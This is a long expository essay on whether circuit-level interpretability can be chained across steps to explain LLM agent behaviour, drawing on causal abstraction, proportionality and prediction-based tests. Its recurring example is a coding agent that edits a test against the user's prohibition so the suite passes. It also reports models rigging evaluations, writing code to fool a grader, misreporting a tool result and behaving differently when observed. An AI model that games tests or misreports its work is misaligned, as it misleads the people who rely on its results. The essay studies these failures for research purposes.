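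The closed-system assumption is that whatever produces an outcome lies inside the model. Aghzal and colleagues give the example of a web agent that visits a site before and after a content update, or at a busy hour and during maintenance. Its internal computations could be identical on both visits even though the outcomes differ. Current interpretability methods work entirely within the model, so they can't account for the difference. This assumption matters most for the strong reading, because it concerns something outside every forward pass. It is also the one that Aghzal and colleagues left out of their later, November 2026 paper on web agents, although they still describe changing environments as an obstacle to clean comparisons.

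### Surface-level and trajectory-level failures

Aghzal and colleagues use the three assumptions to classify agent failures. In a surface-level failure, the error is visible in the text the model wrote. One agent, asked to find attractions near the most popular one in Hong Kong, chose the right link but left out a closing parenthesis in the link's identifying code. Badly formed tool arguments and wrongly recalled facts are also surface-level failures. Interpretability researchers have already isolated the mechanisms behind many such errors.

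In a trajectory-level failure, each output may look fine, and the error lies in what the agent decided to do. Another agent had to find Cristiano Ronaldo's statistics for Portugal in all the World Cups on ESPN's website. It searched Google for "Cristiano Ronaldo Portugal statistics" and clicked a result called "Cristiano Ronaldo". Both actions were well formed, but they led to Wikipedia. These failures can start with one bad decision, such as misjudging what a tool call will do, or accumulate, as when an agent drifts from its goal or persists with a plan against the evidence.

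The researchers say that the distinction isn't a precise binary. A larger difficulty is that the trajectory-level group includes very different kinds of error. The agent that went to Wikipedia chose its link in a few forward passes, and a researcher could trace the token that settled the choice. Perhaps features for the player's name outweighed those for ESPN. Gradual drift may have no such token. Failures that build up slowly are the best candidates for the strong reading, but the researchers' own experiments don't test them. Those experiments concern web agents that try to use page elements that don't exist. This is an error in a single action, and a probe could often predict it before the agent had written any of that action.

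### Treating the chain of thought as the computation

Many agents run on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer or act. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Anchors* that studying single passes is too fine-grained for such models because they take their own output as input. The reasoning model studied in the paper has 48 layers, and on hard mathematics problems it wrote an average of 4,208 tokens, or about 144 sentences.

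Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in the slides for a talk on *Thought Branches*, compare a reasoning model's chain of thought to the activations in a forward pass. Researchers study activations to see how a network gets from input to output in a single pass, and the sentences in a chain of thought occupy the same place between question and answer. On this view, a researcher should first work out how the sentences depend on one another. The slides list five obstacles: serial depth, randomness, discreteness, the lack of a gradient and the choice of a unit of analysis.

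Serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. One pass of the 48-layer model has a serial depth of 48 layers. Over 4,208 tokens, the depth can reach about 200,000 layers, because each token becomes input to the next pass. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems, including planning in an uncertain environment, need many operations in sequence no matter how much hardware works in parallel. If so, a model can do some kinds of planning only over many passes, and no circuit for a single pass could contain the whole computation.

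Researchers can, however, inspect the text between passes. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure from researchers at Google DeepMind. The measure is the length of the longest path through a computation that avoids any readable bottleneck. If the chain of thought counts as readable, this depth is proportional to the number of layers, even in a long run. But the measure greatly understates the hidden serial computation if the text doesn't reflect what the model is computing.

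Because a model's tokens are sampled, a single chain of thought is one draw from a distribution over possible chains. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call fully specifying that distribution intractable. If a model had two plausible tokens at each of 200 passes, it could write $2^{200}$ different commands, or about $10^{60}$. Researchers can still estimate averages by having the model write the rest of the chain many times from a chosen sentence.

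Because text is discrete, researchers can run fewer kinds of experiments on it. They can double an activation or reduce it by a tenth, but they can't make the note "the expected value looks wrong" a tenth weaker. They can only replace it with other words, which may differ from the original in several ways at once.

The missing gradient is a related problem. Many methods for finding circuits calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. A tiny change usually leaves the sampled token as it was, and occasionally it flips the token to a different one, so the calculation can't continue into the next pass. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy*, proposes borrowing a solution from reinforcement learning:

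$$\nabla_z\, \mathbb{E}[F(x)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[F(x)\sum_t \nabla_z \log p_z(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a sampled text with tokens $x_t$, and $F(x)$ is a score for the outcome, such as 1 if the agent edits the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Each number in $z$ controls one connection in the network. At 1 the connection works normally, and at 0 it carries the value it would have on a corrupted input. The researcher samples many texts and credits a connection when turning it up makes the tokens of high-scoring texts more likely. For a text of one token, the credit reduces to the change in that token's probability.

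The formula also works for agents, because the environment's factors don't depend on $z$ and so drop out of the gradient, much as they cancel when researchers compare two models on a recorded run. A researcher could therefore estimate how much a connection contributes to test-editing by running the agent many times, without a model of the environment.

The post's author hadn't implemented the method. One commenter worried that small changes early in a long chain could alter the outcome so much that the estimate would be useless. The author replied that if chains are truly chaotic, there is no good way to estimate the average, and that comparing many chains with and without a component might give less noisy results than the gradient.

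The remaining obstacle is deciding what the parts of the explanation should be. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because tokens are too numerous and a paragraph often mixes several steps of reasoning. In a post about the paper, Bogdan and Macar take the weak reading of this view and say they think reasoning models can be interpreted but may need very different approaches.

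The text between passes is only partly comparable to activations. Unlike an activation, which is part of the computation itself, a sentence can influence later passes without describing the computation that produced it. In an agent's run, some of this text also comes from the environment, so it isn't an intermediate state of the model.

### Whether modes of behaviour are harder to leave than to enter

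Feedback through text could also make modes of behaviour persist. A model that has apologised twice has two apologies in its context, which may make a third more likely. In the 2026 preprint *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, Kelly asks whether such modes are harder to leave than to enter. Kelly argues that researchers can't pose this question in terms of circuits, because a circuit has inputs and outputs but no history.

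Kelly proposes to measure the difference by steering. A probe reads from the activations how far the model is in a given mode, such as writing formally. The researcher finds the weakest steering that pushes the reading over a threshold within a fixed number of tokens, and calls its strength $R_{\text{in}}$. Steering in the opposite direction gives $R_{\text{out}}$, the strength needed to get the model out again. The asymmetry coefficient is

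$$A = \frac{R_{\text{out}}}{R_{\text{in}}}.$$

If it takes a strength of 4 to make the model formal and 12 to make it informal again, $A$ is 12/4 = 3. Four explanations of why modes persist predict different results.

| Why the mode persists | Is it harder to leave than to enter? | How the model leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Each token follows from the current context | No, $A$ is about 1 | Smoothly |
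| Training reinforced entering the mode more than leaving it | Only for modes that alignment training shaped, such as refusal | Smoothly, but with more resistance |
| The model's earlier text reinforces the mode | Yes | By gradual decay |
| The mode is a stable region of the model's internal states | Yes, even for neutral modes such as formality | It resists small pushes, then changes suddenly |

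The stable-region account also predicts that resistance depends on how the model entered the mode. Kelly considers this the strongest single test.

Kelly's proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements. Kelly specifies which results would count against it, and accepts that the weights and the input in principle fully determine the model's behaviour at every step.

That concession makes the test of routes hard to interpret. Since the same text gives the same activations, two routes can lead to different behaviour only if they leave different text in the context, or if earlier steering has left altered activations in the cache. An explanation of the later pass could include either difference. A large $A$ would show that researchers must compare several passes to notice the asymmetry, but it wouldn't show that correct explanations of all the passes leave out its cause.

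### What a complete set of explanations would omit

The factorisation of a run's probability allows a direct test of the strong reading. Suppose that researchers could explain the model's factor $p(a_t \mid h_t)$ perfectly, for every history the agent might ever face. The probability that the agent edits the tests at step $t$, an action written $e$, is

$$P(a_t = e) = \sum_{h_t} d_t(h_t)\; p(e \mid h_t), \qquad d_t(h_t) = p(o_1)\prod_{s=1}^{t-1} p(a_s \mid h_s)\; p(o_{s+1} \mid h_s, a_s).$$

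The explanations cover $p(e \mid h_t)$, the probability of $e$ given the history $h_t$, but not $d_t(h_t)$, the probability that the agent reaches step $t$ with that history.

Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the agent edits the tests with a probability of 0.2 if many repairs have failed, and 0.001 otherwise. In a codebase where the test itself is wrong, 90% of runs might reach step 30 after many failures. The probability of an edit at that step is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 18%. In a codebase where the test is right and the bug is easy, perhaps 5% of runs reach step 30 after many failures, so the probability is about 1.1%. The model and the explanation of its response to any given history are the same in both codebases, yet the agent is about 16 times as likely to edit the tests at that step in the first.

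So the strong reading is right that explanations of the model alone would omit the distribution of histories, which depends on both the model and the environment. A better repair by the model at step 12 would change which histories occur at step 30, and so would a clearer error message from the test runner.

But the omission is limited, because the factorisation is exact. The model's factors, the environment's factors and the first observation together determine how often every possible run occurs. They therefore also determine how often the agent drifts or persists with a failed plan, since these are properties of runs. Explaining one recorded run doesn't even require the distribution of histories. The strong reading is persuasive when someone wants to know how often a behaviour will happen, or how it would change in another setting.

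The weak reading is well supported at present. Some tools do connect steps. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues estimate how much each part of a chain of thought affects later parts, using a number of forward passes proportional to the number of parts. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) applies attribution to agents to look for the earlier steps and sentences that drove an action. But Wei and colleagues treat the model as a black box, so their method links pieces of text rather than circuits. Access to a model's internals may not yet help much either. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI agents could predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and agents with tools that read the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

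### Adding a model of the environment

Supporters of chaining can reply to the strong reading by adding the environment's factors to the explanation. This takes little work for the coding agent, whose environment is a set of files and a test runner. A researcher can copy the files as they were at step 9 and let the agent continue from there a thousand times. The real test runner supplies the responses, so nobody has to train a model to imitate it.

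A live website is much harder. The researcher usually can't return it to an earlier state, and its responses depend on stock levels, other visitors and updates that the agent never sees. Aghzal and colleagues point out that existing methods for reconstructing what would have happened in a sequence of decisions assume a known set of states and comparable runs, which aren't available on the open web.

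The researcher could still run the agent on the real site, but would need a great many runs to study rare behaviour. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, observing the behaviour 100 times takes about 100,000 runs. At 30 steps each, that is three million actions on somebody else's website, some of which might place orders or send messages. The site may also change during the experiment, so the early and late runs would come from different environments. A trained simulator avoids these problems, but the resulting explanation applies to the real site only as far as the simulator's pages resemble the real ones, including on the unusual paths an agent takes when something has gone wrong.

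Human users are harder still, because a researcher can't return a customer to their state of mind before the agent's last message and ask for another reply. Researchers usually substitute a second language model that plays the user. The environment's factor then consists of forward passes too, so a complete circuit account would have to explain two networks. A finding that the agent gives in after long pressure would also depend on whether the simulated user gets impatient, changes the subject or gives up at about the point a real person would.

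## The view that agent behaviour needs explanations above the circuit level

A programmer who asks why the coding agent changed the leap-year test would probably rather hear "it gave up on fixing the function and tried to get the tests to pass" than see all 6,000 circuits. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers hold that this short answer, besides being more convenient, identifies the cause of the edit better than the circuits do.

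AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points out that people can't explain their own decisions in detail, and argues that a terabyte-sized model probably can't be described briefly enough for people to grasp. But a summary of circuits would also be short, so the need for brevity doesn't settle whether the summary should mention goals.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that researchers can explain any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. One of his examples was a cash register. It adds because the rules of addition match what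 people expect of a bill, for instance that the order of the items doesn't change the total. It might add decimal digits from the right and carry, or work in binary, and the digits might be stored on toothed wheels or in electronic circuits. Someone could know everything about the wheels and still not realise that the machine adds.

A computational description of the coding agent's step 30 might be that the agent picks whichever action makes the test runner report success. A better-behaved agent would pick the action that makes the function correct while following the programmer's instructions. The two agents could act identically from step 10 to step 20, because repairing the function serves both purposes.

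Several algorithms could lead the first agent to the edit. It might compare the value in the test with its own calculation, conclude that the test is wrong and correct it. Or it might keep a rough tally of failed repairs and switch to the easiest remaining method when the tally gets high. The attention heads, MLPs and weights are at a level below the algorithm, and the chips are at a lower level still.

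Circuits don't fit neatly into any one of Marr's levels. An attribution graph with nodes labelled "test file" and "forbidden by the user" resembles an algorithm, while the matrices behind it are more like hardware. Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a model's output is computed, which is Marr's algorithmic question. So the disagreement is partly about hardware and software, but mostly about whether algorithms for single passes can explain what a whole run was for.

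### Proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave the classic argument for coarser causes in *Mental Causation* (1992). A pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Scarlet is a shade of red, so both "because it was red" and "because it was scarlet" are true in a sense. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so the exact shade made no difference. Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring the effect about and no more specific.

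The philosopher of science James Woodward connects this idea with experiments that recorded neurons in monkeys planning to reach for a target. When a monkey intended the same reach on different occasions, its neurons fired in somewhat different patterns, any of which would have led to the same movement. Woodward concludes that the intention is a better candidate for the cause of the movement than the exact pattern.

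The argument carries over to the test edit if many different circuits would have produced it. Write $E$ for the edit, $g$ for the state of having taken passing the tests as the goal, and $m_i$ for one of the many patterns of activations and connections that could amount to $g$. The goal is the proportional cause if

$$P(E \mid g, m_i) = P(E \mid g) \quad \text{for every pattern } m_i \text{ that realises } g.$$

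If the agent edits the test with probability 0.2 whenever it has this goal and 0.001 otherwise, regardless of which pattern realises the goal, then naming the pattern adds nothing to an explanation of why it made the edit. But the pattern can matter. Half of the patterns might lead to an edit with probability 0.38 and the other half with probability 0.02. The average is still 0.2, but a developer who knows only the goal is missing the most important fact, which is the half that the agent's pattern belongs to.

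Whether the equation holds for real agents is an empirical question, and there is little evidence. The experiment with the impossible sorting task is suggestive, since four models often rigged the evaluation despite having different weights. However, the models may not have shared a goal either. Aghzal and colleagues list as open the closely related question of whether a circuit for planning in a web agent has an equivalent in a coding agent.

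In 2016, the philosopher of science Laura Franklin-Hall pointed out a weakness in proportionality. Without some limit on which variables count, the principle can favour explanations so abstract that they are empty. For example, "the agent was in some state that leads to editing tests" fits the effect perfectly, but the programmer learns nothing from it. The principle also depends on the question. If the programmer wants to know why the agent opened the test file with one command rather than another, the agent's goal is too coarse an explanation, because it would have led to an edit with either command.

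### When a high-level model is faithful

A description of an agent's goal is useful only if it could turn out to be false. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) gives a way to test such descriptions. The researcher writes a high-level model with a few variables and matches each variable to part of the network. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same result as making the corresponding change inside the network.

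The usual change is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a base input $b$ but gives one part of it, $Z$, the values it has on a source input $s$. The same swap in the high-level model $H$ replaces the value of the variable $G$. For a perfect match,

$$f\big(b_{[Z \leftarrow Z(s)]}\big) = H\big(b_{[G \leftarrow G(s)]}\big) \quad \text{for all inputs } b \text{ and } s,$$

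where $f$ is the network's output. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the share of pairs for which the two sides agree.

A toy version of the coding agent shows how two circuits can implement the same variable. Let $a$ be 1 if the agent's repairs keep failing, and let $p$ be 1 if the programmer's prohibition is still in the context. Both are 0 otherwise. The high-level model has one variable, $G$, which is 1 if the agent takes passing the tests as its goal. $G$ is 1 only when $a = 1$ and $p = 0$, and the agent edits the test exactly when $G$ is 1.

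Circuit A has a single feature, $u = \max(0,\, a - p)$, and edits the test if the score $4u - 2$ is positive. In circuit B, the feature $v_1 = a$ responds to the failures, and the feature $v_2 = \max(0,\, a + p - 1)$ responds when there are both failures and a prohibition. Circuit B edits the test if the score $4(v_1 - v_2) - 2$ is positive.

| Repairs keep failing ($a$) | Prohibition in context ($p$) | $G$ | Circuit A: $u$ | Circuit B: $v_1, v_2$ | Score in both | Edit? |
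|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | −2 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | −2 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | −2 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | +2 | Yes |

In one test, the base is a run where repairs keep failing and the prohibition is present, and the source is the same run after a summary has dropped the prohibition. According to the high-level model, moving $G$ from the source to the base will produce an edit. In circuit A, the researcher replaces $u = 0$ with $u = 1$, the score rises to +2, and the agent edits. In circuit B, the researcher replaces the pair (1, 1) with (1, 0) and gets the same result. Both circuits agree with the high-level model on all 16 combinations of base and source.

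A wrong match can fail this check. If a researcher matched $G$ with $v_1$ alone, the same swap would change nothing, because $v_1$ is 1 in both runs. That match agrees with the high-level model in only 12 of the 16 combinations. A feature that is active whenever the agent edits the test can therefore be mistaken for the goal.

The example also gives the circuit side one of its best arguments. Suppose the signal for failed repairs reaches 2 in a very long run, a value no one tested, and the prohibition is still in the context. In circuit A, $u$ is 1 and the agent edits the test against orders. In circuit B, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both 2, the score is −2, and the agent doesn't edit the test. On every tested input, "it took passing the tests as its goal" explained both circuits equally faithfully. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent with a longer job would need to know which circuit it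 had.

Matching high-level variables to a real model's activations is the hard part. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, includes a test of how well they locate such variables inside language models. Supervised methods, which learn from examples where the variable's value is known, found better features than the rest. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the network's vectors. If that holds for agents, researchers will have to suspect that a model has a goal variable before they can find it among the model's features. Matching can also be too easy. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm if the rules for matching variables to activations can be arbitrarily complicated. A match is therefore informative only when the rule is simple, and most researchers use linear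 rules.

### Starting from behaviour

If researchers have to propose the goal variable before they can look for it, they need a basis for the proposal. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this basis should be observations of what a model does in many different settings. They adapt the argument from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues complained in 2017 that new tools for recording and manipulating neurons had drawn attention away from behaviour.

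The best example borrowed to support this view comes from research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists worked out this response in detail by applying electrical signals to the fish's whole body. Only after watching the fish catch prey did they realise that whole-body signals were mostly communication between fish, while prey affected a small patch of the body. When they applied signals to small patches, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments could never have activated. Attribution graphs can miss mechanisms in a similar way, because they show only the features that a particular prompt activates.

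Friedman and Duede direct most of their criticism at researchers who use probes to decide whether a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. A probe may find a direction that separates true sentences from false ones, but Friedman and Duede doubt that this distinguishes believing a claim from merely accepting it. A belief responds to evidence and doesn't change with the stakes, whereas someone who accepts a claim treats it as good enough to act on and may drop it when the practical situation changes.

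The distinction matters at step 21, where the coding agent writes that the expected value in the test looks wrong. Following Friedman and Duede's argument, a researcher could change the evidence by adding a comment to the test that cites the calendar rule, or separately change the stakes by having the programmer's message say that a failing test is fine for today. If the agent doubts the test only when a failure would stop it from finishing, it probably accepted the claim because it was useful. Both experiments need only the transcript and the ability to rerun the agent.

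Friedman and Duede also question what circuits for planned rhymes show. One philosopher had argued that a model isn't fully committed to the word it plans to rhyme with, because a rival word also influences the line. They reply that people plan this way too, and often choose a course of action partly because it leaves a fallback open. Similarly, features for repairing the function and for changing the test might both be active at step 21, and a graph of that step wouldn't show whether the agent was undecided or had a first choice and a fallback.

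To test such claims, they recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Suppose the hypothesis is that the coding agent wants the whole suite to pass, and the rival is that it sincerely thinks the leap-year value is a mistake. The researcher adds a second failing test in a file the agent can't change, so that editing the first one no longer makes the suite pass. An agent that only wants a passing suite now gains nothing from the edit, but one that is correcting a mistake should still edit in about 20% of runs, as before. If the researcher sees no edits in 30 runs, that is strong evidence against the rival, under which the probability of that result is $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.1%. The result would be weaker evidence against the hypothesis that the agent wants as many tests as possible to pass, which is why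 a goal has to be stated exactly before anyone can test it severely.

Their best example of the approach is work on accumulated context. Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models for their views, for instance on whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had debated the question, faced attempts at persuasion or read about it, the researchers repeated both tests. The models' stated views shifted significantly, and their actions shifted with them. The researchers found this trajectory-level effect without looking inside a network.

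Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic work may produce important results, but deny that it is the largest part of the story. In their fish example, observing behaviour led scientists to a mechanism they had missed. This is a reason to study behaviour first, but little evidence about which level gives the better explanation in the end. They also admit that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and that a model may act strategically when it detects that someone is observing it. They regard slow, cautious progress as a virtue, but if an agent might recognise a test environment, more tests of the same kind could all mislead in the same direction. Examining the agent's internals would be most useful in such cases.

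### Several levels at once

*Understanding LLM Agents Requires a Chain of Attribution*, a 2026 preprint by Aghzal, Geva and their co-authors, argues that explaining an agent takes multiple levels of attribution, which combine behavioural analysis with mechanistic interpretability. Attribution here means tracing an outcome back to whatever was responsible for it. This summary of the argument comes from a later study of web agents by Aghzal and colleagues, which they present as work on the mechanistic level alone.

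For the coding agent, such a chain might begin with reruns that show the edit depends on the missing prohibition and on the note at step 21. A method like the one in *The Why Behind the Action* could help find these dependencies. It searches whole components of the run, such as instructions, tool results and pieces of reasoning, before the sentences within them. A circuit would come last, to show how the note and the missing prohibition affected the token that names the test file. Here the higher levels narrow the search, which supporters of chaining also need to do.

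In their earlier position paper, Aghzal and colleagues argue that behavioural evaluation can show that agents fail and when, but not why at the level of internal computation. A rare failure may also never occur during testing. If researchers knew how a model commits to a plan, they could monitor that mechanism and catch the failure before it shows in the agent's actions. They also argue that developers who train a failure away without understanding it may damage the model's internal representations in ways that behavioural tests don't reveal. The argument about rare failures is more convincing, although a probe that predicts a failure could be enough for monitoring even if nobody understood the mechanism.

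*Position*, a paper on accountability for deployed agents from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that interpretability should look beyond circuits and goals to the whole system, including how responsibility divides among interacting components. This might matter in the coding agent's run. If the summary at step 22 dropped the prohibition, the most useful explanation may be that the harness let a summary replace the user's instructions. That explanation involves neither a circuit nor a goal, and the fix would be a change to ordinary code.

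Kelly proposes a level of explanation between circuits and behaviour, which is the path that inference takes through a model's activation space. Kelly describes steering directions as compact signals that redirect this path before it reaches an output. These paths lie inside the network, so explaining an agent's behaviour would still require joining them across its steps, much as it would with circuits.

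### Stories that fit and are wrong

Circuit researchers can reply that it is easy to explain an agent's behaviour by its goals after the event, and that such an explanation can fit everything the agent did and still be wrong about the cause. Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through its inputs and outputs on a finite set of tests. Many different high-level models will match any finite set. Circuits A and B matched on four inputs, so a researcher who had seen only those four would have had no reason to suspect that they differed.

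When Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool result, the output and even some of the internal evidence fitted the explanation that it had lied, but an attribution graph later suggested a more innocent cause.

Most accounts of why agents fail haven't been checked in this way. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises the common practice of collecting finished runs and having a person or a language model label the cause of each failure. HORIZON used a language model to sort the failures in more than 3,100 runs into seven categories, including one for errors that accumulate over the agent's history. The project never restarted an agent from the middle of a run, so it couldn't show that the history was responsible. MAST derived 14 types of failure from 150 runs and found that failures to verify work were also frequent in successful runs, so finding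 one in a failed run isn't enough to show that it caused the failure.

The paper proposes a stricter rule. Anyone who claims that an agent acted because of something in its history should restore the agent and its environment to a saved state and continue the run with only that part of the history changed. For the coding agent, this means deleting the note from step 21 and continuing from just before step 30. If the agent still edited the test in about 20% of continuations, the explanation that it had talked itself into the edit would be wrong, however plausible it sounded.

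Restarting the whole run is a poorer test, because the steps before the deleted note may also change. The paper compares its rule with the established causal interpretability practice of intervening on a fixed forward pass.

This reply supports the circuit side less than it might seem to. It shows that high-level explanations need experiments, but the experiment with the deleted note involves no circuits, and explanations based on features need experiments too. The Opus 4.6 graph is a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the route it shows. The two levels would be easier to compare if both kinds of explanation had to pass the same test. Sokoban is one place to try this, since researchers have both probes that read a network's plan and specific channels that carry the path it will take.

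### Scoring explanations by prediction

Anthropic's CHIVE project comes close to such a common test. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a coding error by Google's model Gemma, renaming the parameters should prevent it. Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a behaviour, so they can't check an explanation against it directly, but they can test this prediction by renaming the parameters and counting the errors.

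CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, produces such cases automatically. It samples 30 responses from a model for each prompt, and a second model reads them and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then investigates each behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, the agent edits the prompt, samples the model again and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers use only the measured results of the edits and don't treat the written explanations as correct, since a language model wrote them and many probably leave out details or are partly wrong.

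To compare tools, the researchers gave a predictor (Claude Opus 4.8 in most experiments) a transcript, a behaviour and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The three tools were a sparse autoencoder; an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations; and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped investigators in earlier exercises on models with deliberately altered training.

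No tool improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictors, even after manual and automated attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. The tools did help in some cases. For a function meant to produce a random number, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating an integer between the minimum and the maximum, which helped the predictor identify the parameter names as the cause. In other cases the output missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

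Karvonen and colleagues also looked into why the tools didn't help. The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but a reader could already see those in the transcript. Their output almost never linked the two causally, so the predictor had to guess the connection from thousands of tokens. This matters for the argument about levels because none of the three tools traces circuits. An attribution graph consists of proposed causal connections, which is the information that was missing. CHIVE is therefore evidence against the usefulness of reading activations, but it leaves open how well circuits would do.

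The test could compare levels of explanation directly by giving one predictor only the transcript, a second the transcript and a statement of the agent's goal, and a third the transcript and an attribution graph. If the goal helped as much as the graph on every kind of edit, that would be good evidence for proportionality. If the graph helped more on unusual edits, such as a context much longer than any before, that would support the view that it matters which of two equivalent circuits a model has.

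Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. Investigators at Anthropic use the tools on more sophisticated conduct, such as a model writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer internal representations. Investigators also tend to make claims about what a model believed, such as that it regarded a way around its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a claim is reassuring only because it implies that the model would have behaved differently if it had believed otherwise. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by intervening.

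The pipeline would also seldom find or explain rare behaviour. Thirty responses are enough to notice that an edit reduces a behaviour from 80% to 20%, but a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses would be absent from about 97% of batches that size. Anyone who can sample the model can learn the effect of an edit by making it, so prediction is most useful where testing the edit is impractical, such as when an agent is using a live website or talking to a real customer.

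The same data can also be used without choosing a level of explanation. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to predict whether particular edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models did substantially better on a kind of question they hadn't seen in training. In these questions, the prompt contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and the model must predict whether removing the hint would change its reply. An agent with this training might be able to tell the programmer that it would have left the test alone if the prohibition had still been in its context. The programmer could act on that without anyone knowing which circuit or goal was responsible.

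## How errors and feedback build up when steps are chained

Suppose a researcher explains each of the 50 steps in an agent's run, and each explanation independently has a 0.99 probability of being right. The probability that all 50 are right is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. If each explanation instead has a 0.95 probability of being right, the probability that all 50 are right is about 0.08.

Rearranging the sum gives the number of steps $N$ at which the probability that every explanation is right falls to $s$, when each is right with probability $p$:

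$$N = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) relates an agent's accuracy per step to the length of task it can complete, assuming that accuracy is constant and independent across steps and that the agent never corrects itself. The same arithmetic applies to explanations. If each step's explanation has a 0.99 probability of being right, a chain of 69 steps has an even chance of being wholly right. At 0.999, the chain can be 693 steps long. But a full circuit account has to cover every forward pass within a step. If a step has 200 tokens and the researcher needs the circuits for all of them, each circuit must be right with a probability of about 0.99995 for the step to reach 0.99.

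### Recovery and shared causes

Agents can recover from mistakes, so this calculation overstates how much errors build up. If the coding agent mistypes a file path at step 5 and corrects it at step 6, a researcher who misunderstood the typo can still explain the edit at step 30.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a model to illustrate how much recovery matters. In the model, a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs have avoided failure after 100 steps. If they recover with probability 0.25 per step, about 60% have. The probabilities are invented, and real agents may do worse. Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs from six systems. The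 original fault typically entered when a run was 18% complete. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover. A language model annotated the runs.

One agent they describe, in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A single explanation probably covers nearly all of those turns, and it will be right or wrong for all the turns it covers.

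When errors share a cause, a chain of explanations can be more likely to be entirely correct than if the errors were independent. Suppose a transcoder lacks a feature that matters in 5% of runs, and every explanation is wrong in those runs and right in the rest. Average accuracy per step is 95%, and all 50 explanations in a 50-step run are right 95% of the time. If the errors were independent, all 50 would be right only 8% of the time.

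The independent calculation becomes too optimistic when a few mistakes are acceptable. If the account still holds with up to ten of its 50 explanations wrong, independent errors at a rate of 0.05 would exceed that limit in about 3 runs in 100,000, while the missing feature exceeds it in 5% of runs. Checking each explanation against its neighbours wouldn't help, because the neighbours are wrong in the same way.

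An agent's errors can also cause further errors. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares consecutive tool calls within the same runs. After a call that left the standard path for the task, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave it too, from a baseline of 18.1%. The pattern looked like gradual drift, with no single wrong turn settling the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result for an older coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. They warn that hard tasks may partly explain such figures, since a hard task produces both the early failure and the later ones.

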